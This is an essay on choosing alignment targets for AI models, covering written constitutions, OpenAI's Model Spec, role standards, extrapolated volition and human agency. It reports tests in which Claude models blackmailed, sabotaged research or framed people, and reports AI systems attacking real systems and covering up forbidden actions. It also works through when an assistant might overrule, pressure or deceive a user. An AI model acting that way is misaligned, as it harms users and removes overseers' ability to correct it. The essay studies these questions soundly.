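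The best argument for this approach is that anyone can read and dispute 16 sentences, while nobody can do that with 100,000 comparisons. If a principle works badly, developers can reword it and regenerate the data. But a principle such as "choose the less harmful answer" leaves nearly all the judgement to the model that applies it, and that model learned what counts as harmful from human text and earlier preference training.

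### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a much longer document of this kind, already had red lines that no instruction can override and a chain of command for settling conflicts between instructions. On 29 October 2026, the company reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company did this because models now take more consequential actions and so need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address.

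OpenAI rejects present preference as the whole target in a passage that the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. It says that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people where they most need its abilities, but that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants risks paternalism. The model should therefore consider how the user might respond to overlooked facts or a chance to think. If someone is about to send an angry email, it can point out that they might regret it. But it shouldn't treat its guess about what they will eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made".

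OpenAI takes the same position on larger goals. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why models should follow the chain of command rather than pursue humanity's benefit on their own initiative.

Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's Spec is solid but finds many of the new examples too easy, because several principles would each give the same answer. Neither the model nor the reader learns from them what to do when principles conflict, as these five often will. Mowshowitz also regrets that OpenAI removed instructions to love humanity and be curious, which the company had classed as style guidance. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models puts more weight on character, while the Spec puts more on rules of action.

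Either kind of document changes a model only once someone trains on it. OpenAI has said that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec and that it is looking for ways to train the principles into them, according to *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

### Do the principles carry over to new situations?

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe how Anthropic trains Claude on its constitution. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional scenarios where an AI agent had an incentive to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime, and it did so 22% of the time. They then trained copies of the model on different datasets, all written by Claude.

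| Training data | Size, in tokens | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Resisting them, with better ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same kind of data, but more of it | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advising users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |
| The same advice, without the final rewrite | 3 million | 19% |

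Thousands of examples of the right action made surprisingly little difference until the answers also explained the action well. To get those explanations, the team added instructions to the prompt, such as to be open about disagreement, and removed these instructions before training. Human preference was a poor guide for selecting training answers. When the team used the reward model from Anthropic's own RLHF, the result was even worse than the 15% in the table.

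The advice data worked best for its size, although in those conversations the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. Claude wrote each scenario from a section of the constitution, drafted an answer, and then rewrote the answer while referring to that section. This is a more elaborate form of the self-criticism method from 2022, and the final rewrite accounts for most of the benefit.

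In another experiment, training on invented documents about the constitution, along with stories in which AIs behave admirably, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. The improvement survived later reinforcement learning. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on scenarios close to the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone. But it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training.

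These results are encouraging, but they come from a company testing its own models on a limited set of scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect the method to stop a model from learning to reward hack in tasks that encourage it. They also found that a model gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what "you" think, so it hadn't fully adopted the character in the documents.

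Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), a colleague at Anthropic, gave a less hopeful account in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions recent cases in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues report the methods that worked best and Lindsey describes the usual outcome. But Lindsey's account is the better guide to what a developer should expect from a new document and set of examples.

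### Standards for a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), starts from the claim that preferences are a poor record of what people value. Suppose two raters both prefer the shorter of two medical answers, one because it is clearer and the other because it leaves out a frightening risk. The reward model is trained on two identical choices. If the clearest answer to the next question is also frightening, the raters will disagree, and no one could have predicted that from the earlier data.

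Some values are also hard to put on one scale. Someone may be unable to decide between nursing and carpentry. If the two careers were exactly equal in value, an extra $500 a year for nurses would settle the matter, but most people in this position would still be undecided. A reward model fitted to many such choices might reasonably predict that 51% will choose nursing with the raise. A policy trained to maximise that model's score, with no KL penalty, would then recommend nursing to everyone.

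And some preferences shouldn't count. If a person wants help harassing a neighbour, the strength of that wish is no reason to satisfy it.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each system with standards for its social role, such as tutor or general assistant. These would be standards that everyone with a stake in the role could agree on, including users and others affected by the system's actions. This is attractive because people can agree on standards without sharing moral views or merging them into one ranking. For example, customers of different religions, or none, mostly agree on how a pharmacist should behave.

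A defender of preferences can rightly reply that agreeing to a standard is itself a preference. But it is a more general one, and it can conflict with what a person wants from a particular response. Someone who wants flattery tonight may also want assistants in general to be honest, especially the one that advises their business partner.

It is harder to say who makes the agreement. A model can't be trained on an agreement that people *could* reach, so somebody has to hold a real negotiation or guess its result. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, tried a real negotiation. About 1,000 Americans proposed principles for a chatbot and voted on them. The resulting constitution shared roughly half of its ideas with Anthropic's own. It left out statements that divided the participants, such as one about prioritising the needs of marginalised groups,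 so a process like this finds common ground but doesn't help a model with contested questions.

The role of general assistant is also new. Pharmacists' standards rest on training, licensing and centuries of complaints, but a chatbot may act as lawyer, tutor and friend within an hour, and those roles call for different conduct. Still, companies have taken up part of the idea. OpenAI's new Spec defines care as including following relevant social and professional norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

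### What people would want if they knew more

A constitution and a professional code preserve the moral views of the time they were written. If the citizens of ancient Athens had written down their values for a machine to enforce, it would have enforced slavery. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, proposed a way around this problem in the 2004 essay *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*.

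In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box B gives him what he wants rather than what he asked for. Yudkowsky extends this to all of humanity. A superintelligent system would predict what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". It would act only where those predicted wishes agree, and objectors could block an action more easily than supporters could get it approved. Yudkowsky later advised against trying this with the first advanced AI, because it is too complicated.

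Nobody can calculate extrapolated volition, but people already use the idea to compare minds. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic calls the choice between the extrapolated volition of Claude 3 Opus and that of a median human "a pretty close call" and says he would probably pick Claude.

Other researchers have tried to draw out considered views from living people. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What Are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, asked 500 Americans how ChatGPT should respond to three divisive questions, including a request for advice about abortion. A chatbot interviewed each person about what matters in such a choice and summarised the answer as a value. Participants then judged whether someone who moved from one value to another had become wiser. The researchers combine these judgements into a network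 of values and propose that the model follow the one judged wisest overall.

In that study, 89% of participants thought the result fair even if their own value didn't win. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked highest, although nobody had named them as experts. But asking which value is wiser still means comparing two options, so the verdicts can form a cycle just as preferences can. An online interview also falls far short of showing what people would choose if they knew more and thought faster.

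### Would considered views agree?

Some evidence suggests that discussion brings people's views closer together. In 2019 the political scientist James Fishkin and colleagues gathered about 500 American voters for a long weekend of briefings and debate. The share of Republicans who thought undocumented immigrants should have to leave before applying to return legally fell from 79% to 40%. Democrats became less keen on some expensive welfare proposals.

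Agreement doesn't show that people have found the right answer, though. Suppose two people place themselves at 0 and 1 on some moral question. After each conversation, the first moves 10% of the way toward the second, and the second moves 30% of the way toward the first. They end up agreeing at 0.25. If the second person were the more stubborn one and the percentages were swapped, they would agree at 0.75, even if the arguments were identical.

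The order of the arguments can matter too. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found in 2012 that the order in which professional philosophers saw moral dilemmas affected their verdicts about as much as it affected other people's. In a later study, asking the philosophers to reflect carefully did not remove the effect. If the order of a few dilemmas can change an expert's answer, a prediction of what someone would think after a thousand years of reflection depends heavily on the course of reflection the system imagines. Joe Carlsmith makes a related point in *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021). He argues that a person has many possible idealised selves, and that choosing among them requires a judgement that has not been idealised.

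Developers can check such a prediction only over short periods. They can have a model predict what someone will think after a week with the relevant facts, then wait a week and ask. No one can do this for the views of a wiser humanity. Yudkowsky's essay discusses a "last judge", a person who would look at the outcome in advance and could only switch the system off. The judge would catch an obvious horror, but an outcome that looks strange to the judge might be either a mistake or the wisdom the system was built to find.

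### One business plan

Suppose a user is about to sign a lease for a café and writes, "Please just tell me it's going to work." Rent and wages will cost $18,000 a month, and each customer brings in $4 after ingredients. The café therefore needs 150 customers a day to break even, but the last café at that address had 60. With 60 customers a day, it would lose $10,800 a month, and the user's savings of $54,000 would last five months.

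| Target | What earns the reward | Likely answer | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present preference | The user's approval tonight | "It's a great plan" | The user loses the savings |
| Written principles | A judge's finding that the answer fits the text | The figures, kindly put, with the decision left to the user | A stock warning that fits the text and changes nothing |
| Standards for a role | Doing what a good adviser would do | The figures, and perhaps a suggestion to delay the lease | No agreement on whether the assistant is an adviser or a friend |
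| Idealised judgement | What the user would want after full consideration | Whatever leads to that outcome | Pressure or deception for the user's own good |

The three alternatives all avoid the sycophantic answer and would usually give much the same advice. They differ when the user has seen the figures and still wants to go ahead. A written principle like OpenAI's would have the assistant help with the lease. So would the usual standards for an accountant, who can warn a client but can't forbid the purchase. Under idealised judgement, the answer depends on whether the assistant predicts that the user would look back on five months of running a café as worth the money. If it predicts regret, it gains by exaggerating the risk until the user gives up.

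Asking the user a year later would be better than relying on tonight's rating, but the later answer would have its own bias. A user who signed and went bankrupt will praise the warning, while one who heeded it never finds out whether the café would have failed and may resent the assistant for the advice.

### Should AI ever decide for people?

In November 2026, a version of this question divided AI company leaders. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand authority to superintelligent systems and think that in many cases it should. They reason that once AI demonstrably cures diseases or prevents disasters better than people can, keeping control becomes irrational or even unethical. They compare this to self-driving cars, which they say people should use if the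 statistics show them to be safer.

Mills cited remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February, Amodei argued that people would want to hand "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. He also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people make worse decisions.

Rivals objected without naming the company. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman of OpenAI said, "I want people to have the agency over the future."

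Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. He wrote that AI should stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up self-determination (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Newsweek). He thought the Axios report had confused AI governing society with AI completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", because they were building much the same products.

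Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with Amodei. But Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times pointed out in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) that the reply did not address the earlier remarks.

Choosing which patient gets a donated kidney is both a task and a way of governing people, so the distinction between governing and completing a task, though useful, doesn't cover every case. A better test may be whether people already agree on what a good result is and can check it. With cars, for example, they can count crashes. They have no similar measure for one possible future economy described in Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, where AI systems distribute resources according to "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in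 humans". Amodei adds that this could be "derived from human values", which makes it resemble extrapolated volition applied to incomes.

### Who can still say no?

Suppose the café assistant has access to the user's email and could cancel their lease-signing appointment. Cancelling is worth +10 if the user would approve on full reflection and −10 if not. The assistant can cancel without asking, or it can ask first and leave the appointment in place if the user says no. Suppose the user is anxious and excited, and 30% of the time gives an answer they would reject on reflection.

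If the assistant is 60% sure that cancelling is right, the expected values are

acting alone: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

asking first: 0.6 × 0.7 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.3 × 10 = 3

so it should ask. At 90% confidence, acting alone is worth 8 and asking is worth only 6. The calculation follows *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), in which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues showed that a system's uncertainty about what people want gives it a reason to let them switch it off. The reason weakens as the system grows more confident, and it can be confident and wrong.

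Present preference doesn't have this problem. If the target is what the user wants now, the user's answer can't be mistaken, so asking never leads the system away from the target, though the system may still learn to influence the answer. If people can be wrong about the target, a system has some reason to overrule them.

Developers can respond with a fixed rule that the model must accept correction, however sure it is. OpenAI does this in the new Spec. A section that Mowshowitz welcomes requires the model to support oversight, correction and shutdown, and to report its disagreements openly. The rule applies to bad corrections as well as good ones, and it doesn't give everyone the same power. Users can override some of the Spec's principles by saying so, but only OpenAI can change the highest ones. Someone who thinks one of those is wrong can complain to the company or use another product.

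A model also has to learn the rule, through the kind of training that Lindsey says often generalises poorly. Data from Kutasov and colleagues give some grounds for hope. The instruction that produced their best explanations had the model argue strongly against rules it found unjust but leave the final decision to people. An assistant that had learned this well would tell the café owner plainly that the savings will run out in five months, and would help them read the lease if they still wanted to sign.
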